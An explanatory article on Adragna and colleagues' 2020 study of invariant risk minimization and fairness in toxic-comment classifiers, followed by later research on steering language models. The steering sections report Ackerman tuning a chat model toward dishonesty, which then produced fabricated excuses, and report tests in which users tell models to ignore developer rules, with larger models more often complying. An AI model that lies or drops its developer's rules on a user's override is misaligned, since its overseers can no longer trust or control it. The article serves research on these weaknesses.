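# Robert Adragna: Toronto fairness research and the public record on steering language models

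## Adragna at the University of Toronto in 2020

Robert Adragna is the first author of *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020), a University of Toronto paper on fairness in machine learning. Adragna, Creager and colleagues studied toxicity classifiers, models that predict whether readers would find a comment rude or abusive. They took a training method that other researchers had built to keep models accurate in unfamiliar settings and tested whether it also made these classifiers fairer.

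Adragna wrote the paper with Elliot Creager, David Madras and Richard Zemel. They posted it on 12 November 2020, revised it on 2 December, and presented it that month at a workshop on fairness and causality at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Creager's CV lists it as an oral presentation. According to a later version of the CV, machine learning researchers use workshops for smaller projects and work in progress, and the four describe their results as first steps.

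The public record contains little else about Adragna's time in Toronto. His paper lists him and his three coauthors in the Department of Computer Science at the University of Toronto, and mentions no degree or supervisor. Creager (2023), in the Toronto doctoral thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, thanks Adragna among the students Creager had mentored, but doesn't say when this was or what Adragna was studying. The list of supervised students in Creager's CV of August 2026 does not include Adragna. The month before Adragna's paper appeared, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) thanked him and Madras for feedback on an early version of *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization*. Much of the reasoning behind Adragna's paper comes from that one.

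### How a classifier comes to flag harmless comments

Suppose a news site wants software to hide abusive comments. Its engineers collect old comments, ask people to label each one toxic or harmless, and train a model on these labeled comments, called the training data. They then check the model on test data, which are comments not used in training.

A comment about Muslims might be abusive, such as a demand that immigrants go home, or harmless, such as a discussion of politics in a Muslim-majority country or a wish for a happy Eid. Because people write a lot of abuse about some groups, comments about those groups are labeled toxic more often. Adragna and colleagues report that in Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments on news articles, annotators marked about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of comments overall. A model can lower its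 error by treating the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, but it will then flag harmless comments because of whom they are about.

Ordinary training encourages this. It is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average error over all the training data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a comment, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not depend on why a feature predicts the label or whether it will keep predicting it.

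In a hypothetical training set of 2,000 comments, half are toxic, and a certain religion comes up in 850 of the toxic comments and 150 of the harmless ones. A rule that flags every comment mentioning the religion is right for 1,700 comments. A second rule flags every comment containing a word from a list of insults, and it is right 75% of the time, whether or not the comment mentions the religion. ERM selects the first rule. Combining the two would not help, because when they disagree, the first rule is more likely to be right.

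Now the site's owner installs the model on a second site, where members of the religion talk to each other. Here 900 of 1,000 harmless comments mention the religion, but only 100 of 1,000 toxic ones do. The first rule now classifies 200 of the 2,000 comments correctly, while the second works as well as before.

| | Flag mentions of the religion | Flag words on the insult list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the first site | 85% | 75% |
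| Accuracy on the second site | 10% | 75% |
| False positive rate, comments that mention the religion | 100% | 25% |
| False positive rate, other comments | 0% | 25% |

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it handles later, like the difference between the two sites. The mention of the religion is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The reversal here is extreme, but the mechanism is realistic. Adragna and colleagues give the example of a white supremacist forum, where talk of other racial identities may be a strong sign of toxicity, while on a more welcoming forum the link would be far weaker. They add that developers had already encountered this brittleness in Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google backs.

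The last two rows of the table concern fairness. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags. Group fairness compares this rate between groups, which here are groups of comments sorted by whom they are about, not by who wrote them. On both sites, the first rule flags every harmless comment that mentions the religion and no other harmless comments, though its 85% accuracy on the first site doesn't reveal this. The shift raises the number of harmless comments it flags from 150 to 900. The fairer rule is ten points less accurate than the first rule on the first site, but much more accurate on the second.

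Adragna and colleagues used two standard measures of group fairness. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and also equal false negative rates, a false negative being a toxic comment that the classifier misses. Their measure of the distance from this ideal averages the two gaps:

$$\Delta_{EO}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,|FPR_0-FPR_1|+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|FNR_0-FNR_1|$$

The subscripts stand for comments that do not mention the group and comments that do. A score of zero is perfectly fair and one is as unfair as possible. The first rule scores one and the insult list scores zero. The other measure, demographic parity, measures only whether the classifier flags the same share of comments in each group, toxic or not. By that standard the insult list does badly on the second site, where it flags 30% of the comments that mention the religion and 70% of the rest, because more of the rest are toxic. So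 a classifier can pass one test of fairness and fail another. In an interview with RBC Borealis, the AI research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, Zemel made the general point that fairness is defined differently in law, economics and human rights, and that there is no single agreed definition.

### The group's earlier work on fair representations

Zemel held a research chair in machine learning at the university and co-founded the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. He supervised Creager's doctorate. Madras was also a doctoral student. In *Predict responsibly*, a University of Toronto news item about his research, he argued that many algorithms predict accurately but handle their own uncertainty poorly.

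Their best-known approach to fairness changes the data before a classifier uses it. A representation is the list of numbers a model converts its input into, and a fair representation keeps what is useful for the prediction while removing information about a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. Zemel co-wrote one of the early papers on the idea in 2013. Creager's thesis describes a 2018 version by Madras, Creager, Toniann Pitassi and Zemel, in which several networks train together. An encoder converts each record into a representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, and an adversary predicts the sensitive attribute from the same representation. Training rewards the encoder when the classifier succeeds and the adversary fails, so that, ideally, the representation retains little information about the attribute. The researchers wrote different objectives for the adversary to match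 different definitions of fairness, including equalized odds. They also tested whether a representation stays fair when reused for a new purpose, with ten prediction tasks on a health dataset, each about a particular medical condition.

A 2019 follow-up dealt with combinations of sensitive attributes, using a representation that stores information about each one separately so that a user can decide later which to remove. By 2020 the group had also turned to causal questions. Creager's publication list includes a 2020 paper, again with Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, on what happens when a decision system changes the population it makes decisions about, as in lending or education.

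Learning fair representations with an adversary requires the sensitive attribute for the training examples, which organizations often cannot collect without legal or ethical trouble. The method also removes all information about the group, whether or not its link to the label is stable. Research on distribution shift suggested instead removing information whose link to the label is unstable.

### Groups and environments

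Domain generalization studies how to train models that work on data from a new source. The training data usually comes from several environments, which are subsets where the spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees. For example, two comment sites could be two environments. Fairness researchers had already borrowed from the neighbouring field of domain adaptation, and the early fair representation methods came partly from it. Creager and colleagues argued that the connection goes beyond borrowing, and that many methods in fairness and domain generalization have the same mathematical form.

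In their account, researchers in both fields pick a statistic and try to equalize or optimize it across the values of a variable $e$, which is the environment in domain generalization and the demographic group in fairness. For instance, the same formula can be used to minimize the loss in the worst environment or for the worst-off group. Domain generalization researchers choose the statistic with the expected test data in mind, while fairness researchers choose it according to what they think fairness requires in the case at hand.

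The parallel that matters most for Adragna's paper concerns invariance. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the features that a model extracts from an input $x$. The features are invariant if, for every value $h$ that they can take and every pair of environments,

$$E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=E[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]$$

The same features should imply the same chance of toxicity in every environment. In the invented example, the mention of a religion does not meet this condition, since 85% of the comments that mention it are toxic on one site and 10% on the other. The insult list does, because 75% of the comments it flags are toxic on both sites. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Adragna and colleagues later tested, is meant to find features that meet the condition by favouring those for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

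If $e$ stands for a demographic group and the model's output is a single score, the equation becomes a fairness condition called group sufficiency, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. Creager and colleagues pointed out that the penalty term in the practical version of IRM pushes a model directly towards this condition. This was useful because researchers had found group sufficiency hard to optimize in neural networks.

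Some fairness methods look for badly served groups without being told who belongs to which, and Creager and colleagues adapted this approach to find environments. Their method starts from an ordinary model, searches for the split of the training data on which that model's features are least consistent, and then trains for invariance across the split. They tested it on 1994 US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They altered the data so that the relationship of race and sex to income in training was reversed in the test. An ordinary neural network got 31.1% of the test cases right, and an earlier fairness method got 61.3%. The new method got 78.8% without using race or sex labels. The paper acknowledges that all these figures are optimistic, because the researchers used data from the shifted test to choose settings. The method also depends on the ordinary model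 relying on the spurious feature. On an image task where it didn't, the inferred environments didn't help.

I think the numbers above only partly support the hope that robust training makes a toxicity classifier fairer, if "fairer" means equal error rates.

On the second site, the insult list has the same error rates for both groups of comments but badly violates group sufficiency, because 25% of the flagged comments that mention the religion are toxic, compared with 96% of the other flagged comments. The result about group sufficiency therefore doesn't carry over to equalized odds. Adragna and colleagues also used different environments from those in the fairness reading, where each environment is a group. Each of their environments contains both comments about the group and comments about other things, and the environments differ in how strongly mention of the group correlates with toxicity.

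An outside summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) compared invariant features to "fairness through blindness", the policy of deleting attributes such as race and gender from the data. The comparison fits comments only loosely. People can refer to a group in countless ways in the text itself, so there is no column to delete, and a model has to learn to disregard the group.

Creager and colleagues also noted that a better algorithm may not be able to undo unfairness that comes from how people define a task or collect the data. Earlier research on toxicity labels, for example, had found that annotators were more likely to call a comment toxic if it involved certain demographic groups. A classifier that reproduces such labels equally well for every group still reproduces that bias.

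Theory left open whether a method built for robustness can make a classifier fairer when its training data are biased, so Adragna and colleagues tested this experimentally.

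## The 2020 experiment on toxic comments, and how its method has fared

A feature that predicts toxicity better on one comment site than on another may fail on a third. ERM pools the training environments, which discards information about such differences. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed IRM in 2019 to use that information.

### What IRM minimizes

IRM divides a model into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns a comment into features, and the second, a classifier $w$, turns the features into a prediction. Ideally, IRM finds the features with the lowest total error for which a single $w$ is the best possible classifier in every training environment. Checking that condition exactly is too hard in practice, so the inventors replaced it with a penalty. Adragna and colleagues tested this practical version, which minimizes

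$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. $\Phi$ now produces the prediction score, and $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score. The gradient is the rate at which the error in that environment would change if $w$ moved away from 1. If the gradient is zero, rescaling the scores would not help there. Otherwise the model is too confident or too cautious for that environment, and the penalty grows with the square of the gradient. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and when $\lambda$ is zero the formula reduces to ERM.

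Suppose the 2,000 training comments from the previous section's invented site come from two environments of 1,000 each. Mention of the religion matches the label for 90% of comments in the first environment and 80% in the second, but only 10% in the test data. The wording (whether a comment contains a listed insult) matches the label for 75% of comments in both environments and in the test data. Across the pooled training comments, mentions match the label 1,700 times, as before, so ERM still favours them.

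The penalty is calculated here with toxic coded as $+1$, harmless as $-1$, and the squared error $\tfrac12(w\Phi-y)^2$. A model that relies on mentions scores comments that mention the religion $+c$ and the rest $-c$. Its gradient is $c^2-c\,r_e$, where $r_e$ is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, which is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Pooled error is lowest at $c=0.7$, where the gradients are $-0.07$ and $+0.07$. The model is then too cautious in the first environment and too confident in the second, and only $c=0$ makes both gradients zero. For a model that relies on the wording, $r_e$ is 0.5 in both environments, so $c=0.5$ also makes both gradients zero.

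| Invented example | Relies on mentions | Relies on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, summed over environments | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Squared gradients, summed | 0.0098 | 0 |
| Quantity minimized by ERM ($\lambda=0$) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Quantity minimized by IRM with $\lambda=100$ | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on the test data | 10% | 75% |

Of these two models, the one that uses the wording scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 25. A real model could also mix the features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, solved the same problem with mixtures allowed and found that the practical version of IRM still selects the stable feature alone when the penalty weight is unlimited.

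### The experiment

Adragna and colleagues built the same structure from real comments. They used the roughly 450,000 comments in Civil Comments that annotators had labeled for thirty-two demographic groups, and combined some of these groups into four identities: Black, Muslim, LGBTQ and "NeuroDiverse", which covers mental illness and learning disability. They counted a comment as being about a group if its score for that group was above zero, a low threshold chosen because positive labels were scarce. They left out comments about more than one of the four identities.

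For each identity they made two training environments and a test environment, all the same size. Half the comments in each were toxic, and half were about the identity. The environments differed only in how often toxicity and the identity went together. In one training environment, 80% of comments were either both toxic and about the identity or neither. The figure was 90% in the other training environment and 10% in the test environment. The original IRM experiments used the same proportions.

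Sentence-BERT, a pre-trained language model, turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The classifier was logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Adragna and colleagues chose this simple model because they expected it to pick up spurious correlations more readily than a complex one, and so to gain more from IRM. They trained one version with ERM and another with IRM. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. "Familiar" means held-out comments from the training environments, and "reversed" means the test environment.

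| Identity | Method | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, reversed | Equalized odds distance | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | ERM | 85.3 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 10.3 |
| | IRM | 80.6 | 58.1 | 29.8 | 2.4 |
| Muslim | ERM | 84.7 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 9.8 |
| | IRM | 81.1 | 57.0 | 32.5 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ | ERM | 84.4 | 55.7 | 38.2 | 2.3 |
| | IRM | 78.7 | 60.5 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| NeuroDiverse | ERM | 83.0 | 63.0 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
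| | IRM | 80.3 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 5.4 |

IRM was more accurate than ERM on the reversed data for three of the four identities, but lost three to six points on familiar data. The gains were modest, given that random guessing would score 50%. To estimate how well a fully invariant model could do, Adragna and colleagues trained a classifier on comments that mention no identity, and it reached 80.3%. For comments about Black people, IRM closed less than a third of the gap between ERM's accuracy and that estimate.

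The equalized odds figures are not separate evidence of success, because in this design a model that loses less accuracy on the reversed data must also be fairer by that measure. The environments differ only in how often identity and toxicity go together, which falls from an average of 85% in the familiar data to 10% in the reversed data. If a classifier errs towards flagging comments about the group, its equalized odds distance must equal its loss of accuracy between the two, divided by 0.75. For ERM and comments about Black people this gives 49.5, and the paper reports 49.6.

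Demographic parity is a poor measure here. In the reversed data, 10% of the comments about the group are toxic, compared with 90% of the others, so a perfect classifier would have a distance of 80%. IRM's low scores don't show that it came close to this. The difference in toxicity rates also makes the LGBTQ result, which the paper treats as an exception, less worrying. The distance probably rose because IRM began to flag fewer comments about the group than other comments, as an accurate classifier should.

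### What the model relied on

To check whether invariance explained the gains, Adragna and colleagues added an explicit marker of the identity to each comment's features. If ERM was relying on identity, the marker should hurt it more than IRM. ERM's accuracy on the reversed data fell by 8 to 16 points and IRM's fell by 2 to 6, so IRM had reduced the model's reliance on identity without removing it.

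They then looked for the feature that IRM was using instead. They represented each comment as either the sum or the average of numerical representations of its words. Only the sum tends to grow with the length of the comment. With sums, IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed data. With averages, it scored 50%, and ERM fell to 12%. They concluded that the invariant feature was most likely comment length.

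This is weaker evidence than it looks, because summing also makes the inputs larger, and their regularization penalizes the large weights that small inputs need. But if they were right, the model had become fairer by relying on comment length, which doesn't make a comment toxic. They warned that the model might fail on Twitter, which limits length, and that IRM needs environments diverse enough that the only things they have in common are intrinsic to toxicity.

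The researchers also noted that a model has to infer identity from many phrasings, so ERM already relies partly on other features, which leaves IRM less to correct. They added that annotators' bias may make the link between wording and toxicity differ between environments. They chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the reversed data, as the inventors of IRM had done, limiting themselves to 50 random candidates per method. A developer facing an unknown shift would have no such data, so the results are optimistic.

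### When robustness and fairness coincide

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, cited the experiment as a case in which robust training produced fairer classifiers, and worked out when to expect this. They considered tasks in which the label and the sensitive attribute both shape the input, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both shape a chest X-ray. They proved that if a model's predictions satisfy a strict form of equalized odds, its average error stays the same no matter how the correlation between label and attribute changes. The best model with this stability also satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity whenever label and attribute are correlated.

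They tested this on X-rays, using training data in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. A method designed for robustness came closer to equalized odds than one that directly penalized violations of equalized odds.

Toxicity fits their assumptions less well, because annotators read the text and then assign the label. The proof that equalized odds brings stable error relies on only part of those assumptions, namely that inputs with the same label and attribute are alike in every environment. Adragna and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing all their environments from one collection, but it may not hold across real forums.

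A different kind of robustness has also improved fairness on toxicity data. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, trained classifiers to keep their predictions when someone swaps words for near-synonyms. For one model, the combined gaps in true and false positive rates across gender and sexual orientation groups fell from 0.508 to 0.184, but its score on the standard measure of ranking toxic comments above harmless ones also fell, from 0.957 to 0.913. With BERT, a larger language model, the gaps fell from 0.553 to 0.286 without that loss. These results support the broader idea behind Adragna's paper, but not IRM in particular.

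### Where the penalty goes wrong

IRM had already drawn criticism when Adragna's paper appeared. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, came out a month earlier. It describes a model that nearly satisfies IRM's practical objective and matches the ideal invariant model on most of the training data, but behaves like ERM on data far from the training data.

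Kamath and colleagues found a failure in a much simpler setting. If the wording in the invented example is right 90% of the time, and mentions are right 80% and 75% of the time in training, the wording is the better feature everywhere. Yet the practical version of IRM relies on mentions more than ERM does. When mentions are right only 10% of the time, the practical version's error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM.

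The cause is the shortcut in the penalty, which checks only whether scaling all the scores up or down would help. Some mixtures of the two features pass that check in every environment without being invariant, and adding more training environments of the same kind doesn't fix this. In the two-feature case with squared error, such mixtures exist only if the stable feature is right more than about 85% of the time. Adragna and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 80% for their comments, so this failure probably doesn't explain their modest gains, although their model had many more features and used a different loss.

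Kamath and colleagues also showed that IRM is fragile when data is limited, because small sampling errors can leave no useful model that satisfies the condition exactly. A very large $\lambda$ then pushes the model towards scoring every input zero. They knew of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. Adragna's paper had already raised the tuning problem, but it did not discuss the gap between the ideal condition and the penalty.

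Another objection applies even if IRM works as intended. In *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (2021), Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues argued that full invariance can discard useful information. A remark about an identity may be hostile on one forum and ordinary conversation among members of the group on another. The researchers proposed grouping similar environments into clusters and requiring invariance only within each cluster. Their experiments used simulated data, and they acknowledged that it was unclear how to form the clusters with real data or tell which cluster a new comment belongs to.

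In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023), Choraria and colleagues described a case where one cause of the outcome has a constant effect and another has an effect that changes sign between environments. IRM keeps only the first cause, even when the sign of the second's effect is known. They cited Adragna's paper as an example of applied work in a field that seldom accounts for such problems. This criticism is only partly fair, because Adragna and colleagues had warned that biased labels might undermine invariance, though they did not test for this.

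### Finding environments without labels

Adragna and colleagues needed identity labels to build their environments, which many websites lack. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) applied their method for inferring environments to Civil Comments in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, the later version of their paper on fairness and domain generalization. The method chooses the split that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible for the ordinary model. For this large dataset, they used a shortcut that amounted to separating the comments the ordinary model had classified correctly from those it had got wrong.

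Accuracy on the group of comments where the model did worst rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, while average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. A method with access to the group labels reached 69.8% on the worst group. But the second stage of training used group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which minimizes error in the worst environment, so the result provides little evidence about IRM. The researchers also used group labels in the validation data to choose settings. *Discovering Environments with XRM* later criticized methods of this type for being sensitive to how long the first model is trained.

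The choice of environments matters even when labels are available. Adragna and colleagues modelled their experiment on Colored MNIST, an image task in which colour corresponds to identity and digit shape to wording. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports 66.8% test accuracy for IRM when colour mismatches the label in 10% of images in one training environment and 20% in the other, as in Adragna and colleagues' experiment. With 20% and 80%, accuracy rises to 72.2%. The greater contrast makes the spurious feature easier to detect, but it also makes colour useless on average in this case, so ERM would gain little from relying on it either.

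### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

On realistic data, IRM has seldom kept the large advantage it showed on Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, found in an influential benchmark that carefully tuned ERM was hard to beat. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints their figures, in which ERM scored 85.5% and IRM 83.5% on one set of images, and ERM scored 77.5% and IRM 78.5% on another. These results are old, but *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also reports poor performance for IRM on real image datasets.

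There is less evidence on text, but it supports the same conclusion. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents software for testing robustness to changes in data sources, cites a 2021 case study in which IRM brought little improvement over ERM in judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper adds that IRM's advantage depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. Adragna and colleagues had deliberately made the correlation strong, which favours IRM.

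Researchers still use Civil Comments to study the original problem, often with other methods. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares ERM, reweighted ERM and Group DRO. Group DRO made the scores equally reliable across groups, but only by making them unreliable for every group.

*UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding and removing spurious features in text classifiers, reports a trade-off between false positives and missed abuse that average accuracy does not show. Compared with the mean of three alternatives, the method was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments about each, by up to 5.9 points.

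The basic error also persists in at least some classifiers. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier that took about a minute to train on a desktop workstation did worst on harmless comments that mention Black people, classifying only 44.0% of them correctly.

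## After 2020: later positions and the question of steering

Public sources don't establish what Adragna has done since 2020. Searches found no later position, personal page or research profile explicitly attributed to the Adragna who wrote the 2020 paper. They also found nothing by him on steering, which means changing a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

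Christopher Ackerman wrote *Representation Tuning* (2024), a post and paper on steering a model towards honesty. Steering is still relevant to the problem in Adragna's paper because it is another way to control which features a model uses.

### How steering works

The simplest recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as honest and dishonest answers. A researcher runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, write the recipe as

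$$v=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h\;-\;\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h,\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from the two sets, $h$ is an activation during generation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. Two honest prompts give $(2,1,0)$ and $(4,1,2)$, which average $(3,1,1)$. Two dishonest prompts give $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,3,0)$, which average $(1,2,1)$. The steering vector is the difference, $(2,-1,0)$. If the model later computes $(0,3,2)$ while writing an answer, steering with $\alpha=0.5$ changes this to $(1,2.5,2)$, and the remaining layers use the new numbers. With $\alpha=-0.5$ the result is $(-1,3.5,2)$, which should make the answer less honest. A real layer has thousands of numbers, and the usual method adds the vector again at every token (a word or piece of a word).

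The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the honest prompts are also longer, the vector will partly represent length, so a steering vector can pick up a spurious feature just as a classifier can. Ackerman encountered a similar problem when he steered a model towards dishonesty on true-or-false questions. The model increasingly answered "false", whether or not that was a lie.

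### Ackerman's honesty experiment

Ackerman did the work as a project for an AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact and finished the first version in June 2024. He later presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop. He used Llama-2-13b-chat, an open chat model that Meta released in 2023.

His aim was to make steering permanent. Ordinary steering has to alter the activations every time the model runs. Representation tuning instead fine-tunes the model's weights until it produces activations close to the steering vector by itself. The loss depends on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. Apart from a constant factor, the paper's version is

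$$L=\frac{1-\cos(h,v)}{2}$$

In the example above, the original activation $(0,3,2)$ has a cosine similarity of about $-0.37$ with the steering vector, so its loss is 0.69. The steered activation $(1,2.5,2)$ has a loss of 0.53. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

Ackerman got the vector by showing the model factual statements with either an instruction to be honest and a correct label, or an instruction to be dishonest and an incorrect label. He compared representation tuning with steering and with token tuning, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the desired answer, "A" or "B".

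In the post, representation tuning did worse than token tuning on plain true-or-false items. The token-tuned model was much better at calling true statements false and false ones true, while the models he representation-tuned for dishonesty tended to call everything false or answer almost at random. But on questions about everyday moral choices, representation tuning had the strongest effect in both directions. When asked how to explain being late for work after a night of partying, the dishonesty-tuned model chose to blame the traffic and added details about gridlock and a possible accident.

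The paper changed the method in two ways. The post had taken the vector from a statistical summary of the activations, and the paper used the difference in averages. It also added a token-based loss to keep the output coherent, although the post had called such a combination too tricky and unnecessary. The weakness on true-or-false items then disappeared. Ackerman also let the models answer moral questions at length, and had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge which of two answers was more honest. These are GPT-4's verdicts on 20 questions:

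| Compared with the original model | More honest | Less honest | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered towards honesty | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Token-tuned on true answers | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Representation-tuned for honesty | 60% | 15% | 25% |

The ten-point lead over steering is a difference of only two answers, and Ackerman reports that it was not statistically significant. The advantage over token tuning is better supported. It also appeared on 21 prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, such as a travel agent's commission on a resort with many complaints. On these prompts, GPT-4 rated the representation-tuned model more honest than the original 76% of the time and less honest 10% of the time. Representation tuning on simple facts had changed the model's behavior in quite different situations, while token tuning on the same facts had not.

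It is less clear whether the change would survive an attempt to undo it. Ackerman reported in the post that the honesty-tuned model resisted later steering towards dishonesty and that the token-tuned model did not. Jan Wehner, a doctoral student working on activation engineering at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, objected that the comparison favoured the honesty-tuned model, because Ackerman had trained only that model to be less like the vector he then used in the attack. Wehner suggested using automated attacks such as GCG, which searches for text that makes a model misbehave. He also asked for standard tests of general ability, since Ackerman had checked only how well the models predicted ordinary text.

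Ackerman agreed about the ability tests. On robustness, he replied that token tuning was the existing approach and he was proposing an alternative, so a head-to-head comparison was fair. That is reasonable for someone choosing between the two methods, but it doesn't address Wehner's main point. Resistance to one known vector is weak evidence of resistance to an attack the developer did not anticipate. The paper's main results omit the robustness test, and its conclusion lists robustness to steering and to malicious prompts as future work.

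### Steering against prompting

Asking a model to be more honest, or to talk about bridges, is simpler than steering it. Early steering research seldom compared the two methods on a large scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared them using 500 concepts for each of four test settings on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model had to respond to an instruction while working in an unrelated concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

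Prompting averaged 0.894, the difference in averages 0.239, and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a large dictionary of features, 0.165. Steering more strongly didn't help much, because with every steering method it made the answers less relevant to the instruction. The difference in averages was still among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present in a text, so a direction can be good evidence that a model is representing something even if it is a poor way to control what the model writes.

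*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, disputing the earlier verdict against them. Its method sets the steering strength separately for each feature-label pair.

Other researchers improved the vectors by training them. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). RePS trains the vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Adding the trained vector makes the model favour the answer with the concept, while removing its direction from the activations makes the model favour the other. This brought the performance of a single steering vector much closer to that of prompting, but a gap remained on larger models. With Gemma-3-27B, RePS scored 1.269 and prompting 1.547.

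RePS had a clearer advantage when a user tried to override the developer's instructions. The researchers gave models rules against certain kinds of output, then prompted them to ignore those rules. On the 27B model, suppression by prompt scored at most 0.275, while suppression with a RePS vector scored 0.734. Larger models were more likely to abandon the developer's instructions because they were better at following the user's. When users didn't try to override the rules, prompting was better than RePS at suppression too.

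Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompting worked so well. They measured how a prompt changes a model's activations and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. The usual steering method adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore trained an intervention that estimates a separate strength for each token, and taught it to reproduce the changes made by successful prompts. Applied at every layer, it beat prompting on AxBench:

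| Overall score on AxBench, layer 20 concepts | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Single vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Intervention trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the smaller model, the gain came with noticeably less relevant answers. At the same level of coherence, the method was also slightly better than prompting at giving two Llama models undesirable traits such as sycophancy, and clearly better on a Qwen model. It was not consistently better on formatting instructions. Combining steering with a prompt raised compliance with those instructions but made certain models somewhat less coherent.

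### Side effects and reliability

AxBench measures only two kinds of damage, irrelevant answers and clumsy language. A steered model might also get worse at mathematics, become more biased or comply with harmful requests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on a much wider set of measures. On both Gemma-2 models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting method also caused more side effects overall.

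On 50 concepts with the 2B model, the method that imitates prompting raised the concept score by 1.31 points out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the relevance score by 0.48, compared with 0.11. When Yang and colleagues gave instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods still inserted the concept about as well as in English, but they usually did more damage to the rest of the answer. For the method that uses a plain difference in averages, the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61.

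Steering still has some advantages over prompting. A developer can adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt, and the RePS results suggest that it can be harder for a hostile user to overcome. The tests were also limited to open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and many of AxBench's concepts concern particular words or topics, which are easy to request in a prompt. The results are weaker evidence about a disposition like honesty, where a model might correctly interpret the prompt and still not follow it.

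The effects of steering also vary more than average scores show. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes steering vectors as effective on average but inconsistent in the size of their effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that success varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, and can decline under distribution shift. It hypothesizes that steering should work more reliably when the two sets of activations used to make the vector are well separated. If so, a developer could spot some bad vectors before using them.

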